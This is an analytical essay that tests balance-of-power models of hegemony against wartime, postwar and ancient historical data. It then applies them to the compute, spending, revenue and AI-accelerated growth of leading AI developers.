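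Without a hegemon, at least one equilibrium leaves no state safe, but others may leave a state safe. For example, with resources of 8, 6 and 4, all three allocations with a sole survivor are still equilibria under the new preferences, because a state that switched from one enemy to the other would at best gain one point and lose one.

### When safety brings growth

Resources stay fixed in all the games so far in this section. Zhang and colleagues also let them change. They assume that safe countries tend to prosper, and support this assumption with data on economic growth. At each step, the model picks one state at random. A safe state gains one unit (up to a fixed maximum), a state in danger loses one, and a precarious state keeps what it has.

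The state then revises its allocation, choosing an improvement if it can find one. Otherwise, it keeps its aid to friends unchanged and does not increase its attacks, provided this loses it no points. It may still withdraw attacks that achieve nothing. It never directs more resources at another state than it needs to change that state's condition.

Suppose three enemies have 11, 6 and 4 units, and each can grow to at most 20. If the hegemon, with 11, directs 6 units at the second state and 4 at the third, both are precarious and stay at 6 and 4, while the hegemon grows to 20. It has no reason to direct more at them than it takes to keep them precarious, so it does not crush them.

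In this model, a balanced allocation protects states from decline but also stops their growth, because it uses up the surplus they would need to grow. If the resources are 8, 6 and 4 and the two sides match on every front, all three states are precarious and their resources never change. If they were friends and kept their resources at home, all three would grow to 20.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the process comes to rest after a finite number of steps. When a state that is not in danger revises its allocation, the number of precarious states never falls. They used this to show that from any starting position, at least one sequence of steps leads to a resting point. Since the number of possible allocations is finite, the random process eventually follows such a sequence. The resting point is also a Nash equilibrium of the game with fixed resources.

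Once the process has come to rest, no state is in danger and every safe state has reached the maximum. But a state that has lost everything and that nobody attacks has zero support and faces zero threat, so it counts as precarious in the model, and therefore as a survivor.

### Simulations with 100 states

Zhang and colleagues then simulated this process on random networks of 100 states, varying the number of links and the share that were hostile. They ran each simulation until it settled, then recorded the states' average resource and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every state has the same amount. Adding links lowered the average resource and raised inequality, and so did increasing the share of hostile links.

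They also examined how the arrangement of hostile links matters when their number is fixed. A network is *structurally balanced* if it divides into two camps with only friendly links inside each camp and only hostile links between them. This kind of balance doesn't depend on the camps' strength, and one camp may be far larger than the other. *Frustration* measures how far a network is from such a division. Computing it exactly takes too long for large networks, so they approximated it.

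When links were sparse and few were hostile, networks with lower frustration had clearly higher average resources and lower inequality. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, at a given level of conflict, more structurally balanced relations promote a more prosperous and equal world.

This is consistent with the result that two blocs almost never have a balanced allocation, because the simulations measure growth, which a balanced allocation prevents. A world of two unequal camps can do well by this measure because many of its members are safe.

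The two camps may also be far more unequal in size than the Cold War blocs. In the sparse networks, about 8 per cent of all possible links exist, and about 8 per cent of those are hostile. To be structurally balanced with so few hostile links, a random network of 100 states has to divide into camps of roughly 4 and 96. About 69 states would then have no enemies, compared with about 53 if the hostile links were scattered at random. A state without enemies can normally grow to the maximum. Lower frustration may therefore raise the average partly by concentrating hostility on a few states, which is not a good model for peace.

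To check whether their results depended on the details of the process, Zhang and colleagues allowed fractional resources, made growth random but faster on average for safer states, and let each state choose its best response. The main patterns remained. The only difference was that in sparse networks where most links were hostile, the correlation between frustration and inequality changed from −0.14 to 0.13, which is weak in both cases.

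In all of these simulations, no state changes its friends or enemies, even as some states grow to the maximum and others shrink. Enemies therefore never become allies to oppose a state that is about to become a hegemon, although much of balance-of-power theory since Hume has been about that response.

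## The historical record and the data

Zhang and colleagues also ran their game on data about real alliances, disputes and resources to see whether it could identify the states that suffered war or economic decline. Neither test measures margins, so the results show how well the game identifies endangered states, but not whether real states match their rivals on every front.

### War on a state's own territory

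Zhang and colleagues built a signed network for each year from 1939 to 1945, using data from the Correlates of War project, a long-running project on international conflict. A link between two states is positive if cooperative incidents between them outnumbered conflicts that year. They measured each state's resources with the project's Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages the state's share of the world total on six measures: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population.

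Because the game can have many equilibria, Zhang and colleagues started it from random allocations, let one state at a time switch to its best response, and recorded the equilibrium reached. They describe 10,000 such runs for each network. A state's *survival likelihood* is the fraction of the resulting equilibria in which it is not in danger. Poland's value for 1939 was 0.845, meaning that 84.5 per cent of the random starting points led to an equilibrium in which Poland was not in danger. This figure is not the probability that Poland would escape invasion.

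They predicted war on a state's territory whenever its survival likelihood was below 0.5, and reported an average accuracy of 76.8 per cent. They called this competitive because earlier quantitative studies typically reach 60 to 75 per cent. But accuracy depends heavily on how common the outcome is, and only 57 of the 393 cases in the appendix, each covering one state in one year, involved war. Always predicting "no war" would have been right in 336 cases, or 85 per cent. By the same listing, the game's predictions were right in 297, or 76 per cent.

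The survival likelihoods still contain some information. War occurred in 34 per cent of the cases with a value below 0.5, but in only 6 per cent of the others. Part of this difference comes from the Americas, where the 22 states were usually safe in the game and none had a war at home. Without those states, the figures are 36 and 13 per cent.

Most of the game's mistakes were false alarms. It predicted war in Australia, New Zealand and South Africa in all seven years, which accounts for 21 of its 79 false alarms. All three had powerful enemies, and the game doesn't include distance, so an enemy on the other side of the world counts as much as one across the border.

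Zhang and colleagues present these results as predictions for the following year, but the outcomes they list match events of the same year. For 1939, they list war in Poland and peace in France, Norway and the Netherlands, which Germany invaded in 1940. The dispute records include wars, so the game's inputs included some of the conflicts it was supposed to predict.

A real forecast would compare each year's survival likelihoods with the outcomes listed for the next year. This is possible in 319 cases:

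| Rule | Correct for the same year | Correct for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Survival likelihood | 297 of 393 (76%) | 238 of 319 (75%) |
| Always predict no war | 336 of 393 (85%) | 273 of 319 (86%) |
| Expect no change from this year | – | 291 of 319 (91%) |

The game is almost as accurate at real forecasting, but both simple rules are still more accurate. It was most useful at the start of the war. All three rules were correct for 48 of 60 states in 1940, but the game's values for 1939 identified eight of the twelve states that had war at home, including France, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, while the rule that expects no change identified only Finland. Once the war had spread, a state's current condition was a much better guide to its next one.

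The data also contain serious errors. Zhang and colleagues list China and the Soviet Union as free of war at home throughout 1939 to 1945, although Japan was fighting in China the whole time and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Correcting China's seven entries and the Soviet Union's for 1941 to 1944 lowers the game's score for the same year to 290 and the no-war rule's to 325. Some of the relations are equally doubtful. The United States and Britain appear as enemies in 1939 and 1940, and so do Germany and Italy, which had signed a military alliance in May 1939. Better data might raise or lower the game's score, so the score is weak evidence for or against the theory behind it.

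### Growth after the war

The second test covers 1955 to 2002. Zhang and colleagues predicted that a country's economy would grow in the next year if its survival likelihood was above 0.5, and reported an average accuracy of 80.79 per cent. Economies usually grow, however, so the obvious comparison is a rule that always predicts growth. The appendix gives enough detail to make it for four years:

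| Year | Survival likelihood | Always predict growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 84% | 92% |
| 1967 | 78% | 82% |
| 1979 | 80% | 82% |
| 1991 | 75% | 75% |

In 1991, the simple rule was ahead by one country. Over the four years, the game predicted 17 declines and was right about three: Iran and Cambodia in the 1979 test and Iraq in the 1991 test. It missed the other 67 or so declines.

Because almost every country had a survival likelihood of 1, the game's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the world economy. It was 92 per cent for 1956 and 58 per cent for 1983. Zhang and colleagues cite the growth data to support the model in which safe states gain resources and endangered ones lose them. That assumption is plausible for a country under attack, as Iraq was in 1991, but the data do not show that safety explains growth in general.

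### Has any state held more than half?

CINC is convenient for finding hegemons because the shares of all states add up to one. No state has reached one half since the data begin in 1816. The United States came closest, with about 38 per cent in 1945, when war had ruined most of its rivals. Britain had about a third in 1816, but the data for that year cover only 23 states and leave out China, so Britain's true share of world capability was smaller.

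One half is very hard to reach on the index, and a country can dominate the world's industry and weapons and still fall well short of it. To pass one half, a state's six shares must add up to more than three. If a country has 6 per cent of the world's people and 10 per cent of its city dwellers, its shares of military spending, soldiers, steel and energy must average more than 71 per cent.

If we count only the great powers, however, the United States was a hegemon in 1945. A state with 38 per cent of the world total is a hegemon in any group whose members together hold less than 76 per cent, and the United States had more than the Soviet Union, Britain and France combined. By the theorem of 1998, these four states could not have had a balanced allocation if all four had been rivals. But Britain and France were American allies, and the Soviet Union faced the United States with far fewer resources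 by this measure. Many scholars, including Waltz and Özgüler, still treat the Cold War as a balance between two powers.

One explanation is that nuclear weapons made it less important to match a rival's forces, as Burns argued. Another is that CINC measures the wrong things. It gives high scores to states with large populations and heavy industry, and has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s, although American military spending in 2025 was 2.8 times China's. Two reasonable measures can therefore disagree about which state is strongest and whether it holds more than half of the total.

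### Three systems with three great powers

There are clearer cases before 1816 of states that faced exactly two major rivals. After Alexander the Great died, Ptolemaic Egypt, the Seleucid Empire in Asia, and Macedon came to dominate the eastern Mediterranean. In third-century China, the rivals were Wei, Wu and Shu, known as the Three Kingdoms. In the sixth century, during the late Northern and Southern Dynasties, they were Eastern Wei, Western Wei and Liang, though the two Wei states changed their names and a new dynasty replaced Liang.

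Historians have estimated populations and armies for all three systems. The estimates are rough and do not always refer to the same year, but they allow a test against the threshold of one half:

| System | Largest share of population | Largest share of troops |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's successors | Seleucid Empire, 58% | Egypt, 41% |
| Three Kingdoms | Wei, 70% | Wei, 60% |
| Late Northern and Southern Dynasties | Eastern Wei, 53% | Eastern Wei, 57% |

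Whether a balance was possible among Alexander's successors depends on which resource is counted. The Seleucids had more than half of the people, Egypt had about 57 per cent of the tax revenue, and neither had more than half of the soldiers. A government that used the wrong measure could have wrongly concluded that a balance was impossible.

Wei was a hegemon by both measures, but it did not conquer Shu, the weakest of the three states, until 264, fifty years after the system formed. Wu held out until 280. The Yangzi River protected Wu, and mountains protected Shu. Wei also had long borders to guard in other directions, and political instability at home limited its attacks for more than three decades. Shu and Wu could not match Wei on every front, as an allocation model would correctly show, but in this terrain they did not need to. Jervis argued that a state can survive a deficit if it can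 defend itself with fewer forces than its attacker.

The sixth-century case shows the opposite danger. Eastern Wei began with about 200,000 troops, while Western Wei had only around 50,000 even in the 550s. But Western Wei, later called Northern Zhou, reformed its army and took land from Liang during Liang's civil war. By 575 it could field 170,000 soldiers, and two years later it conquered its eastern rival. No model with fixed resources could have predicted that the state that began strongest would be the one to disappear.

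These systems were also violent. The study that found them unusually warlike counted nine "central wars" in 174 years of three-power systems, or about one every 19 years. Central wars are intense conflicts that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. They occurred once every 35 years with two great powers and once every 39 years with more than three.

With only nine wars, the rate depends heavily on how we separate one war from the next. Fighting among the Three Kingdoms hardly stopped, so we could treat it as one long war instead of three. The rate would then fall to one every 25 years, which is still high. The three cases also come from only two regions, and may have been violent for reasons other than having three great powers.

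The second-strongest state started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. The study suggests that the second state can hope to become a hegemon by defeating the first, and does not expect the third to help the first. This fits poorly with Wagner's argument that a state under attack can count on help before its enemy becomes too strong. The third state often opposed the strongest, but not reliably. Wu declared allegiance to Wei in 217 and then attacked Shu in 219, while Western Wei seized much of Liang in the 550s. In both cases, a weaker state attacked its only possible partner against the strongest.

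In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues surveyed eight ancient and non-European systems. They found that balancing often failed, and rejected the idea that international systems generally tend towards balance. This is strong evidence against Waltz's prediction, but not against the 1998 theorem, which does not predict that states will balance.

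### Why conquest can end in hegemony

In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013), the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica offered a reason to expect hegemony instead of balance. In their model, societies compete for a fixed number of units of land. A society's strength is the amount of land it holds multiplied by the power it gets from each unit. At most one unit changes hands in each period, and chance plays a part, but stronger societies are less likely to lose land. A hegemon in this model is a society that holds all of the land, not just more than half.

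The simplest version has two societies. While both have land, each is equally likely to gain or lose a unit. Once one of them has everything, it is much less likely to lose its first unit to a rebellion. Suppose there are 10 units, and let x be a hegemon's chance of losing its first unit divided by the chance of losing a unit in an ordinary contest. In the long run, the land must pass from any division to the next as often as it passes back. If x is the same for both societies, each of the nine divisions without a hegemon is therefore x times as common as either hegemony. The share of time under a hegemon is then:

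2 / (2 + 9x)

| Value of x | Share of time under a hegemon |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 18% |

Hegemony is common here even though the two societies are evenly matched in every ordinary contest. Land changes hands at random until one society has all of it, and that society then keeps it for a long time.

Outsiders can prevent this. Levine and Modica suppose that some forces live behind a barrier such as a sea or a desert, where nobody in the region can conquer them, but can still help to break up a hegemony. If outsiders have strength A and the hegemon has strength S, the hegemon is safe from everything except very unlikely events only when:

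(A + S)/A > φ

Here φ is a threshold greater than one. If φ is 3, a hegemon with strength 10 is safe only if the outsiders have less than 5. Levine and Modica proved a similar result for any number of societies. When outsiders are weak and setbacks for a secure hegemon are very rare, the region spends nearly all of its time under a hegemon, usually the one with the greatest possible power. When outsiders are strong enough, other divisions of the land remain common.

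Levine and Modica found that conquest favours institutions that collect high taxes and spend them on power, even if other institutions would make people better off.

#### What separates this from the allocation models

The main difference is that land won in one contest adds to the winner's strength in the next. In Özgüler's model, resources stay fixed, so three states with 8, 6 and 4 units can match each other indefinitely. But if the strongest takes one unit from the weakest in a lucky victory, the states have 9, 6 and 3, and the strongest is a near-hegemon. A second lucky victory worth one unit makes it a hegemon, and a balanced allocation becomes impossible.

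Conquest alone does not guarantee hegemony. States in Wagner's game can also seize resources, but they look ahead and turn on a partner that is about to become too strong. In Levine and Modica's model, conflict results mechanically from rivals living close together, and societies do not choose whom to fight or when to change sides. Their prediction of hegemony therefore depends on assuming both that victories accumulate and that nobody reliably organizes against the winner. The historical failures of balancing make the second assumption more plausible.

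#### The evidence from long-lived empires

Levine and Modica compared the prediction with several regions that had few internal barriers:

| Region | Period | Share of time under a hegemon |
|---|---|---|
| China | 221 BCE to 2013 | 72% |
| Egypt | 2686 to 1069 BCE | 87% |
| Persia | 550 BCE to 651 CE | 84% |

The choice of dates favours the theory, because each period begins and ends with a hegemon. China's begins with the Qin unification. Including the roughly 250 years of the Warring States before it lowers the share from 72 to about 64 per cent. The choice of regions matters too. Levine and Modica count England as largely hegemonic on the island of Britain since 1066, although Scotland was an independent kingdom for most of the Middle Ages. Still, the long periods of unity in China, Egypt and Persia are hard to reconcile with any general tendency towards balance.

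Levine and Modica acknowledge two large exceptions, India and post-Roman continental Europe. They explain both by the strength of outsiders. England repeatedly supported the weaker side in European wars from behind the Channel, and Scandinavians had raided the continent before that. Invaders from Central Asia attacked India from behind mountains and deserts. They estimate that England's population was about 8 per cent of continental Europe's, Scandinavia's was 5 per cent of continental Europe's, and Central Asia's was about 5 per cent of India's. Mongolia's was only about 0.2 per cent of China's, which they think explains why China was more often united.

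Population is a poor measure of these outsiders' strength. If it were accurate, outsiders one twentieth as strong as a hegemon could keep a region divided, which would imply that φ is at least 21. Horses may explain part of the mismatch between population and strength, since Central Asia was much better suited to raising them than India was.

The Mongols are an even more awkward case. They conquered all of China despite their small numbers, and Levine and Modica count the Mongols' Yuan dynasty as one of China's hegemonies. Outsiders can therefore create a hegemony as well as prevent one. England's influence in Europe came partly from its policy of supporting the weaker side, as well as from its strength and its safety behind the sea.

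### When outsiders support the weaker side

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Intervention and Peace*, studied this policy. They returned to two societies and assumed that a society becomes more likely to gain land as it grows. Without outsiders, one society soon conquers the other. They then added outsiders who help whichever side falls to a certain amount of land. Their example is the Korean War in 1950, when American forces landed as North Korea was close to winning, and China entered the war when North Korea was close to losing.

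The result depends on how early the outsiders step in. If they wait until one side has almost nothing, their help may come too late to stop the stronger side from winning. Slightly earlier help can save the weaker side but leave it small, with only occasional fighting along the border. Levine and Modica call this a cold peace.

Moderate outside intervention in a war can be worse than either very little or a great deal. Suppose two sides hold 11 units of land between them, and outsiders support either side once it is down to 3. Each side can then recover after a defeat, and its holdings may move back and forth between 3 and 8 units, which can make the war much longer and bloodier than if help came later. If outsiders instead step in at 5, each side always has 5 or 6 units, and the conflict stays small.

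Levine and Modica compared these predictions with wars since 1945. Wars with little outside involvement were usually short. The 1948 war over Palestine lasted about nine months, and the first war between India and Pakistan lasted about a year. The war between Iran and Iraq lasted eight years. Several foreign governments armed or financed Iraq, so this war may fit the theory better than Levine and Modica thought. They list no outside powers for it, which makes it look like an exception.

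A balance that protects the weaker side can lead to more deaths than a quick defeat. Sri Lanka's civil war, which Levine and Modica classify as a cold peace, killed about 20 people per 100,000 each year for 26 years, or about 520 per 100,000 in total. The war between India and Pakistan lasted one year and killed about 250 per 100,000.

Rwanda in 1994 shows that a shorter conflict is not necessarily better. Levine and Modica present it as a case where the lack of intervention let one side win within months and bring peace. Their figures imply that about 1,700 people per 100,000 died in those three months, more than three times the per-capita death toll of Sri Lanka's 26-year war. They also reverse the roles of perpetrator and victim in the genocide, in which Hutu extremists killed most of the victims because they were Tutsi.

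## Do the leading AI developers fit the model?

The largest of the handful of companies competing to build the most capable AI systems are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. They somewhat resemble the great powers to which they are often compared, since there are more than two of them, they are of broadly similar size, and each watches the others closely. But Özgüler and the modelers who followed him had states in mind. To apply the theorem about half of all resources to companies, we have to decide what counts as a state, what counts as its resource, and what it would mean to direct that resource at a rival.

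### Who the players are

The companies are the obvious players, but some of them depend on each other for the hardware they need to compete. Among states, the nearest equivalent would be an army that leases its barracks and guns from a country it might have to fight. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

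We could instead treat a developer and its cloud suppliers as one player. Li and Morse require that all members of such a group be friends and have the same relations with every outsider. Anthropic, Amazon and Google meet neither condition, because Google competes with Anthropic, and Google and Amazon have both signed contracts to also supply Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

States, the third candidate, fit the premise of anarchy much better than companies do, and they can decide where chips go, as the United States does with its export controls. But the American government does not own the data centres on its territory. Counting all their computing power as an American resource assumes that the government could take control of it in a crisis.

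### Does anyone hold more than half?

AI developers need large numbers of specialized chips to train their models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI measures this computing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
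|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

None of the five is close to being a hegemon. The intervals are wide, but even if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, it would have only 44 per cent. If all five were rivals, they would therefore have infinitely many balanced allocations.

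The five together also use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and AI for fields such as biology. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the compute in operation at 10 to 15 per cent.

If we count the chips a company owns instead of those it uses, Google comes first, with about 25 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have very small shares by this measure. Epoch AI's ownership data also show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about 35 per cent of the five companies' total.

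The result is similar for capital spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Amazon's share of the four companies' total is about 30 per cent. Using the low end of the ranges in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) raises that share only to 31 per cent. Adding SpaceX, with up to $88 billion, lowers it to 27 per cent.

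As with states, the answer can depend on who is counted, but here only a very short list produces a hegemon. In any group of three from these five companies, the largest spender plans to spend less than the other two combined. Amazon comes closest to half the total in a group with Meta and SpaceX, where it plans to spend $220 billion and they plan to spend a combined $233 billion.

Merging companies changes the result much more than leaving them out. Anthropic's two main suppliers, Amazon and Google, together plan to spend $425 billion of the $828 billion, or 51 per cent. If we wrongly treated the three companies as one player, we would therefore find a hegemon where there is none.

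Revenue is more concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. The whole market for generative AI was approaching $200 billion, so Anthropic had about a third of it. Among companies that only develop models, Anthropic had more than half the revenue, since those other than Anthropic and OpenAI earned very little by comparison.

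That majority depends partly on how the companies count revenue. When customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. The list also leaves out Google and Meta, which make money from AI mostly through advertising and other products.

The result is different when the players are states. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. By this measure, the United States is a hegemon, though it accounts for only a third of the world's military spending. If every other country were its rival, no balanced allocation could exist.

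Chip smuggling does not change that conclusion. Epoch AI's highest estimate for smuggling to China through 2025 is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 8 per cent of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide. Even if all of it were subtracted from the American share, the United States would still have well over half.

#### Capability cannot be added up

The quality of a developer's models may matter more than its chips or its income, but the theorem does not apply to quality. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. We can rank these scores and compare the gaps between them, but adding them makes no sense, because two developers with a score of 83 each would not equal one with 166. The scores therefore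 have no meaningful total of which a developer could hold half.

Resources are also a poor guide to capability. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States the previous year and $12.4 billion in China. The United States had 96 per cent of the two countries' combined investment, but its best AI model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of China's best. These figures leave out state funding and the internal budgets of large companies, so the true difference in spending is probably smaller. Even so, a balance-of-power model that treats strength and resources as one number seems unable to describe both the large gap in investment and the small gap in performance.

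### What a company directs at its rivals

In Özgüler's model, a state divides its entire resource among fronts against particular rivals. Applied to the three developers with the most compute, the formulas for three states give one balanced allocation: OpenAI directs 1.07 million H100-equivalents at Google DeepMind and 0.67 million at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic each direct 0.52 million at the other. These numbers do not correspond to anything the companies do.

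The leading AI developers spend most of their money on building capacity. Google said about 65 per cent of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and the other 35 per cent on data centres. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and the other half to run models for its customers. None of these resources are directed against a specific rival.

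Some of the AI companies' spending is aimed at particular rivals. A company can cut prices in a market where it has one main competitor, buy up chips that another needs, or hire away a competitor's staff. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers very large pay packages to join Meta, which comes closer to the model than spending on data centres does. But spending aimed at particular rivals is a small part of the total, and nobody has measured how each company divides its spending.

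The balance-of-power model is hard to apply to AI developers because two rivals rarely have a market to themselves, a difficulty Burns saw when he compared Powers to firms. AI developers mostly sell to the same customers, so if OpenAI improves its coding model, it becomes a stronger competitor to Anthropic, Google and everyone else at once.

If three developers have strengths of 8, 6 and 4, and each can use its whole strength against every rival at the same time, the margin between any two is the difference between their strengths. The first leads the second by 2 and the third by 4, and no division of the 8 would change this. A balance then requires all three to be exactly equal, as with two states. The threshold of one half no longer applies, because it depends on a strong state having to divide its strength among several rivals.

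A leader in such a system does not get weaker when more rivals appear. Ten developers with a strength of 4 each have a combined strength of 40 only if they pool their work, whereas the strengths of ten small states automatically add up against a hegemon that has to face them all.

The leading AI developers fall somewhere between these extremes. A developer can use the same trained model in every market, but it must divide its resources among those markets, including the chips that run the model and the engineers who adapt it for particular customers.

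#### Knowledge spreads

A state in the model keeps its resource, but an AI developer's discoveries tend to leak out through publications, departing staff and products. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performed as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

Imitation can keep a leader's share from growing. Suppose a leader's strength doubles every six months and each rival copies everything the leader does six months later. The leader is then always twice as strong as each rival. With three such rivals, the leader's share of the total stays at two fifths.

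Developers know this and try to slow it down. When Anthropic removed evidence from an outside study of its research in November 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement.

#### Companies do not live under anarchy

Companies are subject to courts. Anthropic can rent a data centre from SpaceX because both expect a judge to enforce the contract, whereas no state in Wagner's game can rely on another's promise. In that game, the danger to the third player comes from a binding agreement between two strong ones. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. It can also block a merger that would create a dominant firm, which nothing in Özgüler's model can do.

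Governments can also decide how fast the whole group moves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown among the leading developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the call, but President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Without a government to enforce the slowdown, each company has to trust the others to keep to it, so in this respect the companies are more like states than their legal position suggests.

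#### Dominance with less than half

A developer might also come to dominate with far less than half of all compute, if its methods let it do more with each chip. In Levine and Modica's terms, it would get more power from each unit of land. A developer with a share s of all compute has more than half of all effective strength if it gets more than

(1 − s)/s

times as much from each chip as its rivals do. For OpenAI's 28 per cent among the five developers, that is about 2.5 times. With 10 to 15 per cent of the world's compute, it would need between about 6 and 9 times.

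One of the main disagreements about AI is whether such a lead is possible. Some writers expect that a system able to do all AI research by itself would soon give its developer a lead no rival could close. The leads in 2026 were much smaller. In September, for example, OpenAI had a narrow lead in average capability on Epoch AI's index, but it was earning less than Anthropic, and the lead gave it no power over anyone.

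### When the leader grows faster

The theorem assumes fixed resources, which is a fair approximation for armies in peacetime. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. When resources grow that fast, any division of them is soon out of date, and growth rates matter more than current shares.

Suppose a leader has 36 units and its rivals have 64 between them. The leader doubles every 6 months, the rivals every 9.

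| Months | Leader | Rivals together | Leader's share | Part of the rivals' resources left for use against each other in a balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 64 | 36% | 44% |
| 6 | 72 | 102 | 41% | 29% |
| 12 | 144 | 161 | 47% | 11% |
| 15 | 204 | 203 | 50% | None |
| 18 | 288 | 256 | 53% | No balanced allocation |

The leader passes half after about 15 months. To find the date, set the two sides equal:

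36 × 2^(t/6) = 64 × 2^(t/9)

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives t/6 − t/9 = log₂(64/36), or t/18 = 0.83, so t is 14.9 months. The last column shows the share of their resources that the rivals can direct at each other while still matching the leader. It would fall from almost half at the start to a ninth after a year.

The growth rates are based on real ones. Doubling every six months means quadrupling every year, which is how fast OpenAI grew. Nine months is Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. But the starting share is higher than any developer's actual share. Starting from OpenAI's 28 per cent of the five developers' total, the same growth rates would take about 24 months to produce a hegemon.

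The result is also sensitive to small changes in the rivals' growth. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the rivals' compute tripled every year (doubling about every seven and a half months), a leader that started with 36 per cent would need 24 months instead of 15. If it doubled every seven months, the leader would need almost three years.

Epoch AI worked through a similar case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. Their combined share would pass half after a little over three years and reach about 80 per cent after five. They could not then outgrow the industry for much longer, because others would have few chips left for them to take. The two would be a hegemonic alliance only if they acted together, and so far each has been the other's main competitor.

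No developer has kept the fastest growth rate for long. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's faster growth narrows the gap between the two before it can put Anthropic far ahead. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A forecast that extrapolated OpenAI's summer growth would have been far too high by winter.

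A developer's growth can also strengthen its rivals. Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Some of that money will go to Google, which can use it to build more chips for Google DeepMind. In the allocation models, no state pays for another's army in this way, though a threatened state in Niou and Ordeshook's theory hands over resources to survive.

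### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth rates could diverge much further if AI does the research, because a developer with better models would then improve them faster.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that they considered this figure very uncertain.

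Anthropic's researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without it. METR gave this little weight because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

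METR's study covered only Anthropic, and the evidence on other developers is thinner. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. This doesn't measure how much faster their research goes. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI has also said it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, a goal it has not yet reached.

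If only the leading developer speeds up, it pulls away from the others. Speeding up every developer equally also changes the balance, because the leader's advantage in growth takes effect sooner. In the example with 36 and 64 units, suppose AI made everyone grow twice as fast, so that the leader doubled every 3 months and the rivals every 4.5. The leader would pass half of the total after 7.5 months instead of 15.

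Acceleration also widens the gap that a delay in copying creates. If models improve twice as fast, a rival six months behind has as much to catch up on as one a year behind did before. In the earlier example, a leader that doubled every six months was always twice as strong as each of its three imitators and held 40 per cent of the total. If it doubled every three months and they still took six to copy it, it would be four times as strong as each of them and hold 57 per cent.

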